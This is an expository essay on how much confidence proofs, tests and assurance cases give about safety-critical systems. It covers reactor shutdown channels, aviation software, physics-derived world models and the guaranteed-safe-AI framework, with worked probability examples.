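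They divide soundness into three parts: the background theories are adequate (T), the model is adequate (M), and the calculations are correct (C). If errors in calculation are independent of the other two,

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

A proof checker mainly improves P(C). Suppose the three probabilities are 0.9999, 0.999 and 0.99, so that the chance of a flaw is about 1.1 percent. If a checker reduces the chance of a calculation error from one in a hundred to one in a million, the chance of a flaw falls to about 0.11 percent. Even a perfect checker could not reduce it much further, because nearly all the remaining doubt is about the model. For a verified system, an adequate model must also include a specification that fits the requirement.

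Before the RHIC particle collider opened in the United States, physicists considered whether it might produce "strange matter" that could convert the whole Earth into more strange matter. An influential analysis with about 30 steps put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. As Ord and colleagues point out, even a one in ten thousand chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of a flaw somewhere. The analysis did have a flaw. It relied on the Earth having survived past cosmic-ray collisions, which is weak evidence of safety because nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected the mistake. Their new estimate was below 10⁻¹² a year, so the original conclusion was probably true despite the flaw.

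### Why testing cannot remove the doubt

An engineer who distrusts the argument could instead run the system and count the failures, but this works only for moderate reliability. Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, and a system that just meets this standard fails catastrophically on average once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated the testing time for a slightly stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a whole 10-hour flight. Testing a single copy until it failed would take over 1.1 million years on average. Testing ten thousand copies at once would still take 114 years, and the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten.

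Fixing bugs during the test does not help enough. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which one program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later ones take longer to find. Testing can be enough for a system that needs very few inputs and can process them quickly. If it receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough. This exception does not cover flight control systems, which receive ten or more inputs a second.

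Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a person should believe after a test without failures. Suppose the system has run for t₀ hours without failing, its failure rate is constant, and the person has no earlier opinion about that rate. The probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours, the chance of another 1,000 is one half. For the chance of a billion more hours to be one half, the person must already have seen a billion. Someone who wants to be confident after a feasible test therefore has to be nearly as confident before it.

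By the same formula, if the household fills the tank twice a day, a thousand tests of the tank's valve give only a 1,000 / (1,000 + 730), or 58 percent, chance that it will close on time throughout the next year. A technician can learn more by recording how long each closing takes. If every closing took between 1.4 and 1.6 seconds, one that takes more than 2 seconds is much less likely than the count alone suggests, because valves usually slow down gradually. Engineers can also choose a stronger valve than they need. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software normally lacks this continuity.

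The requirement is not too strict either. Even at 10⁻⁹ failures an hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. If testing cannot establish that level of reliability, the extra confidence has to come from another source, and a proof is an obvious candidate.

### Components that may be perfect

The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain has two systems that can shut down its reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code had no mistakes, so the system was allowed to fail on at most one demand in a thousand. The secondary system is hard-wired and far simpler, so engineers could plausibly claim that its design had no faults.

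*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) uses this difference to calculate the reliability of such a pair. Channel A is complex and sometimes fails, while Channel B is simple and "possibly perfect", meaning it may have no design fault that could ever cause a critical failure. The calculation leaves out failures from worn-out hardware, which engineers can treat separately.

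A program with a valid proof may still not be perfect, in the sense of never failing, because the proof may rely on a wrong specification. The proof is evidence of perfection, along with reviews and tests. Littlewood and Rushby interpret the probability of perfection as the proportion of programs that would never fail, out of all those a given development process might have produced for the task.

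It would be wrong to multiply the failure probabilities of two ordinary channels, because both may have trouble with the same demands. Suppose that one demand in a hundred is hard, and that each channel fails on a tenth of the hard demands, independently of the other, and never on the rest. Each channel then fails on one demand in a thousand, so multiplying gives a one-in-a-million chance that both fail. The actual chance is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in ten thousand.

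Perfection avoids this problem. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect. The argument has three steps:

1. The pair fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The pair then fails exactly when A fails and B is imperfect.
3. Whether B is perfect is a fixed fact about B, the same for every demand. If p_A and p_B are known, A's failure on this demand gives no information about it, so the two probabilities can be multiplied.

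The probability that the pair fails on a demand is therefore at most p_A × p_B. If A fails on one demand in a thousand and B has a one in a hundred chance of being imperfect, the bound is 10⁻⁵. Engineers could check the figure for A by testing, and they would need only 99 percent confidence, from the proof and other evidence, that B is perfect. This is much more credible than a claimed failure rate of one in a billion.

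The result assumes that either channel can make the reactor safe by itself and that little machinery connects the two. It also covers only failures to act. A second channel adds another way to shut the reactor down unnecessarily. That may be only a nuisance in a power station, but acting unnecessarily can be dangerous in other systems. The A320's braking logic had to guard against both kinds of mistake.

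A channel that fails once in a trillion demands is imperfect, but nobody would notice the difference between it and a perfect one. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, therefore extends the approach to "quasi-perfect" channels.

### What failure-free operation adds

The possibility of perfection also changes what people can learn from tests. Suppose that an engineer is 90 percent confident that a channel is perfect and then sees it handle 5,000 realistic demands without failing. How much this should raise her confidence depends on how often the channel would fail if it were imperfect:

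| Failure rate if imperfect | Remaining chance that it is imperfect | Chance that it fails on the next demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.07% | 0.7 in a million |
| 1 in 5,000 | 3.9% | 8 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10% | 0.1 in a million |

The figures follow from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. A channel that fails once in a thousand demands would almost certainly have failed during the test, so perfection is a much better explanation of the result. The test is only weak evidence against a rate of one failure in a million, because a channel with that rate would probably have passed too, but such a channel is also unlikely to fail on the next demand. The risk on that demand is highest at a rate in between, close to one failure in 5,000.

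Conservative Bayesian inference uses this worst case. The engineer states only the beliefs she can defend, here the 90 percent, and the method finds the least favourable result consistent with them. No matter how she divides the other 10 percent among possible failure rates, the chance of failure on the next demand is at most about 8 in a million. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst cases of this kind for the probability that software keeps operating without failure.

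Belief in perfection also improves the long-term prediction. It lets the engineer give the channel at least a 90 percent chance of never failing, whereas without any such belief she could give it only about an even chance of surviving another 5,000 demands.

However, most of that assurance came from the 90 percent she started with, and the test cannot show that this figure was right. If the right starting figure is 50 percent, the worst case after the same test is about seven times higher. The tests must also resemble real use, and something other than the disputed specification must decide whether each result is right.

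### Safeguards that share a mistake

Suppose that the specification has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and that testers also use it to judge whether each output is correct. If it is wrong, the program can still be proved correct and pass every test. Even with both kinds of evidence, the engineer should still think the specification is at least 1 percent likely to be wrong.

Littlewood and Rushby's product has a similar weakness. Its third step assumes that p_A and p_B are known, but in practice people have to estimate them, and one discovery can change both estimates. If channel A fails a test because its developers misunderstood the requirement, an assessor should worry that B's developers misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for mistakes common to both channels, and assume that such a mistake always makes the pair fail. Writing P_A and P_B for the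 assessor's estimates in the absence of a common mistake, they get the bound

C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B.

With C = 10⁻⁵, P_A = 10⁻³ and P_B = 10⁻², the bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If better testing and a better proof reduce P_A and P_B to 10⁻⁴ each, their product falls to 10⁻⁸, but the bound stays just above 10⁻⁵. More work on either channel then barely lowers the bound unless it also reduces the shared doubt. British assessors often apply a "claim limit" of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ and accept no claim beyond it, however good the evidence looks.

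Shared mistakes do get past separate safeguards. In February 2005 an Airbus A340 was flying from Hong Kong to London when two of its engines stopped for lack of fuel, although there was plenty in other tanks. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one judged healthier sent the commands. Both had faults, and the one in charge could no longer send anything. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer suppressed its alarm unless both control computers were judged to have failed, so the alarm depended on the same faulty judgement of their health. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam.

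Arguments are easier to defend as independent when they rely on different facts. Ord and colleagues describe a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider that gave three reasons not to fear black holes. Physical theory predicts that small black holes evaporate. If they don't, they probably cannot lose their electric charge, and if charged black holes were dangerous, those made by cosmic rays would already have caused noticeable harm. If that is wrong too, the long survival of dense stars limits how fast a black hole could grow. Each later argument covers a case in which the earlier ones fail, though a mistake in physics could still undermine all three.

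Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) found another way to handle dependent beliefs, which Littlewood and Rushby summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose an assessor is 95 percent confident that A fails on fewer than one demand in ten thousand, and 90 percent confident that B's chance of imperfection is below one in ten thousand. The doubts are 5 and 10 percent, so the chance that at least one claim is false is at most 15 percent, however the doubts are related. The assessor can therefore be 85 percent confident that the pair's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. But this method doesn't show how high the failure probability might be if either claim is false.

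### When doubt accumulates over time

A model that describes the next second well may still go wrong during a long run. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. A verifier derives these guarantees from a safety specification and a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The paper concludes that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system that provably satisfies the specification according to the model can be expected to satisfy it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

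For ε = 10⁻⁶, one error in a million steps, the result depends heavily on the length of the run. The last column gives a weaker bound, 1 − nε:

| Steps (n) | Time at ten steps a second | (1 − ε)ⁿ | 1 − nε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 17 minutes | 0.990 | 0.99 |
| 10⁶ | 28 hours | 0.368 | 0 |

The stronger bound needs the model's probability of error at each step to be at most ε given that it was right at all earlier steps. A limit on each step considered separately is not enough, because the probability that the model is right throughout is the product of its probabilities of being right at each step given that it was right at all earlier ones, and each of these must be at least 1 − ε. Independent errors would meet this condition, but so can some dependent ones.

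The stronger bound can fail if errors in different steps are related. Suppose that in each run exactly one of ten steps, chosen at random, goes wrong. Each step is then wrong with probability 0.1, so the stronger bound gives (1 − 0.1)¹⁰, or about 0.35, even though no run is free of errors. The condition for this bound fails because, after nine correct steps, the tenth is certain to be wrong. The weaker bound gives 1 − 10 × 0.1 = 0, which is right. It holds for any pattern of errors, because the chance that at least one occurs is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

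For short runs the two bounds hardly differ, and justifying ε is the more serious difficulty. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a person with no earlier opinion must see a million correct steps to give an even chance that the next million will be correct. An average over past steps can also mislead. A model of road traffic might be wrong on one step in a million over a year, with all its errors on a single snowy afternoon. The yearly average would then understate the risk to a car that sets out in the snow. A system that searches for errors in its model may also meet them much more often than the average rate.

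The formula also covers only errors in the world model. If the proof is invalid with probability v and the specification fails to match the requirement with probability s, the residual doubt can be as high as nε + v + s. It may be much lower, because many errors in a model are harmless.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend including uncertainty about the world model in the model itself, so that the guarantee weakens where knowledge is poor. This is sensible for doubts someone has thought to represent. But Ord and colleagues note that no argument can fully allow for its own failure, since that would require a further argument at a higher level.

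### Can one number express confidence?

Engineers often use an assurance case to set out the reasons for trusting a system. They start with a main claim, such as "the tank will not flood the house", and divide it into smaller claims until evidence supports each one directly. A proof might support one claim, tests of the valve another and a plumber's inspection a third.

The probability that several claims are all true cannot be calculated from their individual probabilities alone, because it also depends on whether mistakes in them would occur together. Suppose that the main claim needs thirty smaller ones, each 99 percent certain. The probability that all thirty are true is 74 percent if they are independent, could be 99 percent if one mistake would make them all false, and is 70 percent if the possible mistakes never occur together.

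The total also doesn't show what kind of doubt remains. One system might have a doubt of one in a thousand because a valve may be slow, and another might have the same doubt because secrets may leak in a way the model leaves out. A manager who sees only the totals would treat the two systems alike, although more measurements would help only with the valve.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, reports that existing assurance cases have worked well for traditional safety-critical systems but poorly for autonomous systems that rely on machine learning. Their method makes as much of the argument as possible deductive and gives more weight to finding "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt it. Some defeaters, such as a puddle under the tank, suggest that a claim is false. Others, such as the discovery that the technician tested only new valves, weaken the link between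 the evidence and the claim. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), which uses software to search such cases for weaknesses, cites Bloomfield and Rushby's view that no single attribute or measurement can express confidence.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to advanced AI systems and does assign probabilities to the evidence. It argues that comparisons based on these probabilities, such as whether one version of the argument is stronger than another, would help people decide whether to release a system, but it does not rely on them to give an absolute probability for the main claim. Such methods are not yet common practice. In a survey of 19 practitioners that the paper cites, at most two named Assurance 2.0 as a way to gain confidence, and the leading statistical alternatives were named no more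 often.

Giving up numbers altogether also creates a problem. Aviation guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini quote set no numerical limit for software errors, because no available method could establish one with enough confidence, and recommend good practice instead. But if a critical aircraft system has to meet a limit of 10⁻⁹ for all its failures, including those caused by design mistakes, nobody can show that it does without a figure for its software. Littlewood and Strigini thought it better to design the surrounding system so that the software does not have to be so reliable, for instance by adding a separate, simpler safeguard.

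A rough number is therefore useful if it comes with a list of the doubts that contribute most to it. For a simple component with a carefully reviewed proof, Littlewood and Rushby think it is credible to put the chance of imperfection between one in a hundred and one in ten thousand. They admit that, at the time of writing, engineers had no experience of assessing such probabilities. There is even less basis for a figure for a large system in an open environment, such as a missile warning network. A proof alone does not justify a claim of one in a billion for either the simple component or the large system.

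## Can well-tested physics ground proofs about everyday outcomes?

After a proof, much of the remaining doubt is about the model of the system's surroundings. One proposal is to derive that model from the laws of physics, which experimenters have tested far more thoroughly than anyone will test a valve. Dalrymple and colleagues call this a "very ambitious approach". Engineers would prove that their world model is a sound abstraction of the basic laws, meaning that it allows everything they allow. The specification would also require the system to stay within the conditions in which physicists have good reason to trust those laws.

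Physics can ground proofs about everyday outcomes only if its laws are right under everyday conditions and somebody can prove the steps from particles up to valves and wet floors. We have much more reason to expect the first condition to hold than the second.

### What physicists know about everyday conditions

In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021), the physicist Sean Carroll argues that physicists completely know the laws underlying everyday life, including chemistry, biology and technology. He means the laws of the "Core Theory", which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's theory of gravity and applies where gravity is not extremely strong. The Standard Model covers the known particles and every known force except gravity.

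Carroll's argument relies on the Core Theory being an effective field theory. Such a theory describes events up to a maximum energy, called the cutoff, and can leave open what happens above it. Undiscovered heavy particles may exist above the cutoff, but the lower an event's energy, the less they can affect it. Carroll puts the cutoff at about 10¹¹ electronvolts (eV) and everyday energies at no more than about 10⁹ eV. Chemical bonds involve less than 10 eV, which is less than a ten-billionth of the cutoff.

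Lighter particles could also have escaped notice, but only if they hardly interact with ordinary matter. In quantum field theory, if a particle can push on electrons or nuclei, collisions between electrons or nuclei can also produce it. Accelerators would have produced any light particle that interacted strongly enough to matter in daily life. Experimenters have also looked for a fifth force between ordinary objects. Any such force with a range longer than about a tenth of a millimetre would have to be weaker than gravity, which is already too weak to notice between two household objects.

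An effective field theory has a stated limit, so tests below that limit justify confidence in the whole tested range, whereas a thousand measurements of a valve do not show under what conditions the observed pattern will stop holding. This makes the Core Theory a much better premise than most domain assumptions, although it still rests on experience.

Carroll's conclusion leaves out black holes, neutron stars and the early universe, and physicists still don't know what dark matter is. He does not claim that physics is nearly finished, or that anyone can work out everyday events from the Core Theory.

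The claim came under attack in the discussion of Andrew Dickson's post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), which said that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rule sets. Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, cited Carroll's paper in response. A critic objected that cosmic rays often carry more than 10¹¹ eV and reach the Earth every day. Omohundro replied that such particles would be extremely hard for an attacker to make.

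Whether a collision falls within the tested range of physics depends on the energy available in it. When a proton with 10¹¹ eV hits a proton at rest, only about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ eV is available, which is well within that range. Some cosmic rays exceed the range, but they are rare. Even the cosmic-ray bit flips that the seL4 proof leaves out come from processes that physicists understand.

### From particles to ice

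The harder question in the discussion was whether anyone can derive everyday behaviour from field theory. The critic said that physicists use different simplifications for optical fibres, friction, fluids and semiconductors, and that they choose among them partly by measuring the things they want to explain. Somebody who knew quantum field theory but had never seen an experiment on water could not predict how it freezes under pressure, for example into the dense crystal ice VII.

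A commenter who had worked on molecular simulations answered by going through the steps for ordinary freezing:

- The weak nuclear force matters only for certain radioactive decays, and the gravity between molecules is negligible, so a physicist can drop both.
- The strong nuclear force holds nuclei together. Computers can calculate the mass of a proton from the theory, but an oxygen nucleus has 16 protons and neutrons, which is too many for the same method, so physicists use a simpler model of it.
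- That leaves nuclei, electrons and light, which are the subject of quantum electrodynamics. Two very different ways of measuring its basic constant agree to better than one part in a hundred million.
- For large numbers of molecules, chemists approximate the equations and solve them by computer, without adjusting any number to match the measured freezing point.

The commenter argued that physicists know at every step what they are leaving out and why that is safe, and that they can put it back if they need a more accurate answer.

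Actual calculations give each side some support. The most common method, density functional theory, works with the density of electrons instead of tracking them all together. Its equations contain a term that nobody knows exactly, so researchers must choose an approximation. In 2009 Soohaeng Yoo, Xiao Cheng Zeng and Sotiris Xantheas used one of the most common approximations and calculated that ice melts at about 417 kelvin, or 144 °C. Later approximations came much closer to 0 °C, but researchers could tell they were better because they already knew the real melting point.

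Another test is the band gap of a semiconductor, the energy an electron needs before it can move through the material and carry a current. Standard versions of density functional theory underestimate this gap. For silicon they give roughly half the measured 1.1 eV, and for germanium they often give no gap, which would make it a metal. The commenter took this as evidence of the field's honesty, because researchers knew for decades that the results were too low and did not accept corrections invented just to raise them.

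This is a good answer to the suspicion that researchers adjust their calculations until they match, but it does not help a verifier, who needs a proven limit on the error. If the method provably never overestimated a band gap, an engineer could use its result as a safe lower bound. But the evidence that it errs low comes from comparing it with experiments, not from a proof.

The critic also worried that turbulence could conflict with the Standard Model without anyone noticing, since nobody can calculate what the model implies about it. The critic said that scientists often recognise a theory's errors only once they have a better theory, and gave Newton's theory of gravity as an example. It is a poor example, because Urbain Le Verrier reported in 1859 that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory, 56 years before Einstein explained why. Carroll's argument also partly answers the worry about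 turbulence, because a new effect in moving water would have to act through particles and forces, where more precise experiments would probably have detected it.

The commenter and the critic disagreed less than it appeared. The commenter claimed only that a computer of unlimited power, using the Standard Model without approximations, would calculate the right freezing point, and added that the critic was probably right about formal verification. Both can be right, because a theory may imply that water freezes at 0 °C even though nobody can prove that it does.

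Existing proofs are very far from showing that water freezes. Freeman Dyson and Andrew Lenard proved in 1967 that quantum mechanics prevents ordinary matter from collapsing. But freezing means forming a crystal, and it was still only a conjecture that atoms form crystals at low temperature when Xavier Blanc and Mathieu Lewin reviewed the subject in 2015. Mathematicians have had more success with gases. In 2025 Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma announced a proof that derives the equations of fluids from colliding hard spheres, though it covers only very thin gases.

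Engineers work without such derivations. Omohundro himself pointed to a mechanical engineering handbook full of measured values, such as the viscosity of lubricants and the loads that ball bearings can take before they wear out. By Dalrymple and colleagues' figures, about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory about beams, loads and steel later brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade. A proof that a bridge follows the design rules relies on those rules and on tables of measurements, and the accuracy of the Standard Model adds very little to the guarantee.

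### A law outside its range

The simpler laws that engineers use can fail in a house even if the Core Theory never does. Ohm's law states that the current through a wire is the voltage divided by the resistance. A lit 60-watt filament bulb on a 240-volt supply carries a quarter of an ampere, so its resistance is 240 ÷ 0.25 = 960 ohms. An engineer might measure this resistance, treat it as constant and prove that the current never exceeds a quarter of an ampere. But the cold filament's resistance is only about 70 ohms. Each time someone switches the bulb on, it briefly carries more than ten times the maximum in the proof, which could blow a fuse chosen based on that maximum.

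This would not surprise a physicist. Heat makes the atoms in the filament vibrate more, which obstructs the electrons. The engineer could repair the proof by adding the premise that the filament is hot and treating the moment of switching on separately. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for the same kind of premise when they require a system to stay within the range where the theories are accurate. Physicists can work out the boundary of that range for an effective field theory from the theory itself, but for a rule about filaments or lubricants, someone has to find it by experiment or from knowledge of deeper physics, and may not think to look for it.

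### Cost, starting conditions and chaos

Even if physicists agreed on every law and where each one applies, exact calculation would still be hopeless for most things. A full quantum description of n particles, each with two possible states, generally needs 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles this is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a drop of water contains more than 10²¹ molecules.

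Dalrymple and colleagues list this "immense computational complexity" as one of the main challenges. They suggest building world models from modules, much as scientists describe fluids in terms of molecules and molecules in terms of atoms. This saves much calculation, but a sound abstraction also needs a proof for every connection between modules, and we don't have those proofs for water and ice.

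In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds discusses a proposal by Max Tegmark and Omohundro for DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make anything dangerous. He says the quantum chemistry this would require is far beyond the state of the art. In the discussion of Dickson's post, Omohundro described a simpler aim, a machine that makes only sequences with a digital signature from a regulator. That proof would not need the chemistry of living things, because the regulator would have to judge which sequences are dangerous.

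More computing power would not supply the starting conditions, which Dickson treats as a separate obstacle. Nobody can measure the position and speed of every molecule in a glass of water. Letting the model include every possibility consistent with the measurements, as was done for the valve, includes too much here, because the laws that govern molecular collisions work equally well in reverse. If an ice cube melts in a warm drink, reversing every molecule's velocity afterwards would make the lukewarm drink separate into warm water and an ice cube. Such arrangements are extremely rare, but "lukewarm water never freezes" is false if the model includes them all.

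Physicists get around this by making an assumption about probabilities. Molecular chaos, for example, is the assumption in the theory of gases that the speeds of two molecules are unrelated before they collide. Omohundro accepted that nobody can formally justify this assumption in general, though the evidence for it is extremely strong, and proposed adding it to formal models as an axiom. The proof by Deng and colleagues also starts from a statistical assumption about how the spheres are arranged. So even a proof that begins with fundamental physics needs a domain assumption that does not follow from the laws of motion.

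Chaos makes small errors in the starting conditions grow exponentially. If an error doubles at regular intervals, an error of one part in a million becomes as large as the quantity itself after about 20 doublings, since 2²⁰ is about a million. Measuring a thousand times more accurately delays this by only about ten doublings. A sound abstraction can track the whole range of possible values, but that range grows just as quickly, and eventually the model allows almost any outcome.

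This error growth rules out long predictions but is much less serious for a system that keeps measuring. After ten doublings, an error of one in a million grows to only about one in a thousand. If a controller then takes an equally accurate new measurement, the error is back to one in a million. The proof has to cover only the time between measurements, as it did for the tank's one-second readings, provided the controller can still correct whatever has gone wrong.

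Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection from chaos partly by advising that the world model include uncertainty. They also argue that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it can, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This second argument is less convincing, because a system can reach a goal by correcting its course as it goes, without a model good enough to prove in advance where it will end up. A proof of safety also has to cover every route the system might take, whereas the system needs only one that works.

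### Questions that no algorithm can settle

Some questions about matter can't be answered by any general method, however powerful the computer. The spectral gap of a quantum system is the difference in energy between its lowest-energy state and the next one up, and it determines much of how a material behaves at low temperatures. Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) proved in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* that no algorithm can decide, for every possible set of interactions between particles, whether the material has a gap.

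They linked the gap to the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program ever stops. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm answers it for every program. *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (2026) sets out how the link works for a chain of particles:

1. One part of the interactions encodes the running of a program. If the program never stops, the lowest energy of this part is at least 1. If the program stops, that energy falls without limit as the chain gets longer.
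2. This part comes together with interactions that have no gap. The chain can also choose a simple alternative state with energy 0, which is separated from everything above it by a gap of at least 1.
3. If the program never stops, the simple state has the lowest energy and the chain has a gap. If the program stops, a long enough chain can reach a lower energy through the other part, and the gap disappears.

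Anyone who could always decide whether there is a gap could therefore solve the halting problem. Measuring short chains doesn't help, because the gap disappears only when the chain is long enough to contain the program's whole run, and no algorithm can always compute that length. *Undecidability of the spectral gap in rotationally symmetric Hamiltonians* (2024) deals with the same question for interactions with more symmetry.

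A newer paper, *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (2026), shows that an algorithm can calculate upper bounds that come ever closer to the gap inside an infinite chain, but no general algorithm can do the same with lower bounds. An engineer who wants a guarantee that the gap is at least a certain size needs a lower bound.

In practice these theorems exclude very little. They apply to infinitely large systems. For a finite piece of material, the gap is always computable in principle, though the calculation may be far too long. The theorems also rely on interactions designed to encode a program, and according to the 2026 work on one-dimensional chains, the undecidable behaviour is unstable. It is therefore less likely to occur in real materials, which never match a designed interaction exactly. Finally, the theorems exclude only a single method that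 works for every material, so an engineer can still choose a material that can be analysed. Omohundro makes the same point about the halting problem, which does not prevent anyone from verifying a program designed to make the proof easy. For everyday proofs, the amount of computation required is a much bigger obstacle than undecidability.

### Bounds that need no simulation

Omohundro's strongest point in the discussion was that a proof need not follow a system through every moment. His example was a weight on a spring. Let x be its distance from the resting point, v its speed, m its mass and k the stiffness of the spring. The equation of motion is m·a = −k·x, where a is the acceleration. The total energy is

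E = ½mv² + ½kx².

Its rate of change is v(m·a + k·x), and the equation of motion makes the bracket 0, so the energy never changes. As ½mv² cannot be negative, ½kx² can never exceed E, and therefore

|x| ≤ √(2E/k) at all times.

With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and an energy of 1 joule, the weight never goes further than 10 centimetres from its resting point. If the real stiffness is 1 percent lower, this limit rises by only about half a percent, although the same error would eventually ruin any prediction of where the weight is at a given moment. Friction takes energy away, so the proof does not need to model it.

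The bound still depends on the device and on the people near it. Someone who gives the weight another 3 joules doubles the maximum distance to 20 centimetres, and small pushes at the right moments can add far more energy. The spring also has to keep its stiffness, which it loses if it rusts or stretches too far. Brendan (2022), in *A realistic view of formal verification*, a message to a system safety mailing list, suggests that the relationship between an assured design and the manufactured object may be a subtler threat than the difficulty of deriving assurance from accepted science. For example, the factory may have used the wrong steel, and conservation of energy, though about as certain as anything in physics, can't rule that out.

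Conservation can also remove a bad assumption from a design. Suppose the household fills its 100-litre tank from a closed drum instead of the mains, and the tank and drum together never hold more than 90 litres. The tank cannot overflow, even if the valve shuts slowly or jams open, so the engineer no longer needs a model of the valve, the sensor or the software. Strictly, conservation applies to the water's mass rather than its volume, and water expands by about 9 percent when it freezes. Ninety litres would become about 98 litres of ice, which still fits, but 95 litres would become nearly 104, which does not. The proof also assumes that rain cannot get in and that nobody tops up the drum.

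The speed of light gives a different kind of bound. Suppose a computer sends a question to a device and receives the right answer within 100 nanoseconds. Light travels about 30 metres in that time, and the signals had to make a round trip, so whatever answered was at most 15 metres away. A slow cable or chip would use up some of the 100 nanoseconds, so the responder would have to be even closer. The bound therefore holds without any model of how fast the device works.

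It does require an accurate clock, since an error of 10 nanoseconds shifts the limit by 1.5 metres. The question must also be unpredictable, or a distant device could send its answer early. Finally, the computer has to match each answer to the right question. The radar equipment at Thule probably failed to do this with the moon's echoes.

People can defeat the purpose of the test without breaking any law of physics. A correct answer shows that something within 15 metres had the secret needed to produce it. If the owner has copied the secret, an accomplice in the next room could answer while the original device is in another country.

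## What do guaranteed-safe AI proposals assume about their world models?

In 2024, Dalrymple and 16 colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, published a framework called "guaranteed safe AI". They want developers to state the risk of an AI system as engineers state the risk of a bridge collapsing, with a number and the conditions under which it holds. The framework's most ambitious option is to derive the world model from physics.

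The framework has three components. The world model predicts the effects of the AI system's outputs, and the safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier uses both to check the system or its outputs, and produces a proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The AI system can remain a black box.

Some specifications need no world model, such as "the program never prints a sequence from this list", which concerns only outputs. To check a specification about consequences, such as "nobody falls ill because of what the program designs", the verifier needs a description of how designs lead to illness. That description plays the same role as Jackson's domain assumptions, W, and Jackson would call this kind of safety specification a requirement.

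Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a world model that includes every potential future effect relevant to the specification and, if feasible, conservatively overestimates those effects. A model that does overestimate them meets the transfer condition, because it allows everything that can happen in the world. Where overestimating isn't feasible, the model may rule out something that does happen, and developers have to judge how likely that is.

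The framework doesn't promise a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe made this point to a critic who thought it did, and added that the specification can be about probabilities. The correction is fair, but a proved risk of one in a million depends on the world model as much as a proved risk of zero does.

### From no model to every possible world

Dalrymple and colleagues arrange world models in six levels, according to how much safety each would provide if developers succeeded in building it. They say less about what would connect each level to the world, so the last column is partly an inference:

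| Level | World model | What would link it to the world |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data and the software | Tests of the AI system itself |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Comparing its predictions with new observations |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models | The same comparison, and whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have proposed |
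| 3 | One or more causal models that human experts have fully audited | The measurements and reasons behind each part |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | Experiments on the laws, and measurements of the starting conditions |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Nothing about the surroundings, only evidence that the machine runs the program correctly |

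A model at a higher level can still be less accurate than one at a lower level. A black-box simulator trained on a million real valve closings might predict the tank's behavior better than an audited model whose auditors all wrongly believed that the valve shuts instantly. The audited model's advantage is that a plumber can read its assumption about the valve and object to it.

Observations are also weak evidence about situations unlike any in the data. Dalrymple and colleagues say developers should assume that such situations will arise, because powerful AI systems will change their own surroundings. A learned world model may also share the AI system's mistakes if both learned from the same texts. Nathan Labenz raised this worry with Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber, who co-wrote the framework, in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an episode of the podcast he hosts, The Cognitive Revolution. Goldhaber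 expected some overlap and relied on people auditing the world model separately, but an audit can catch only the mistakes that the auditors don't share.

Level 5 limits what a specification can require, though it sounds like the strongest level. The specification must hold in every possible world. A sorting program can meet this standard because it can put every list in order whatever the weather. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that engineers might also want this level for sensors, which is hard to accept. In some possible worlds, somebody is holding a match under the thermometer, so no thermometer shows the room's temperature in every possible world.

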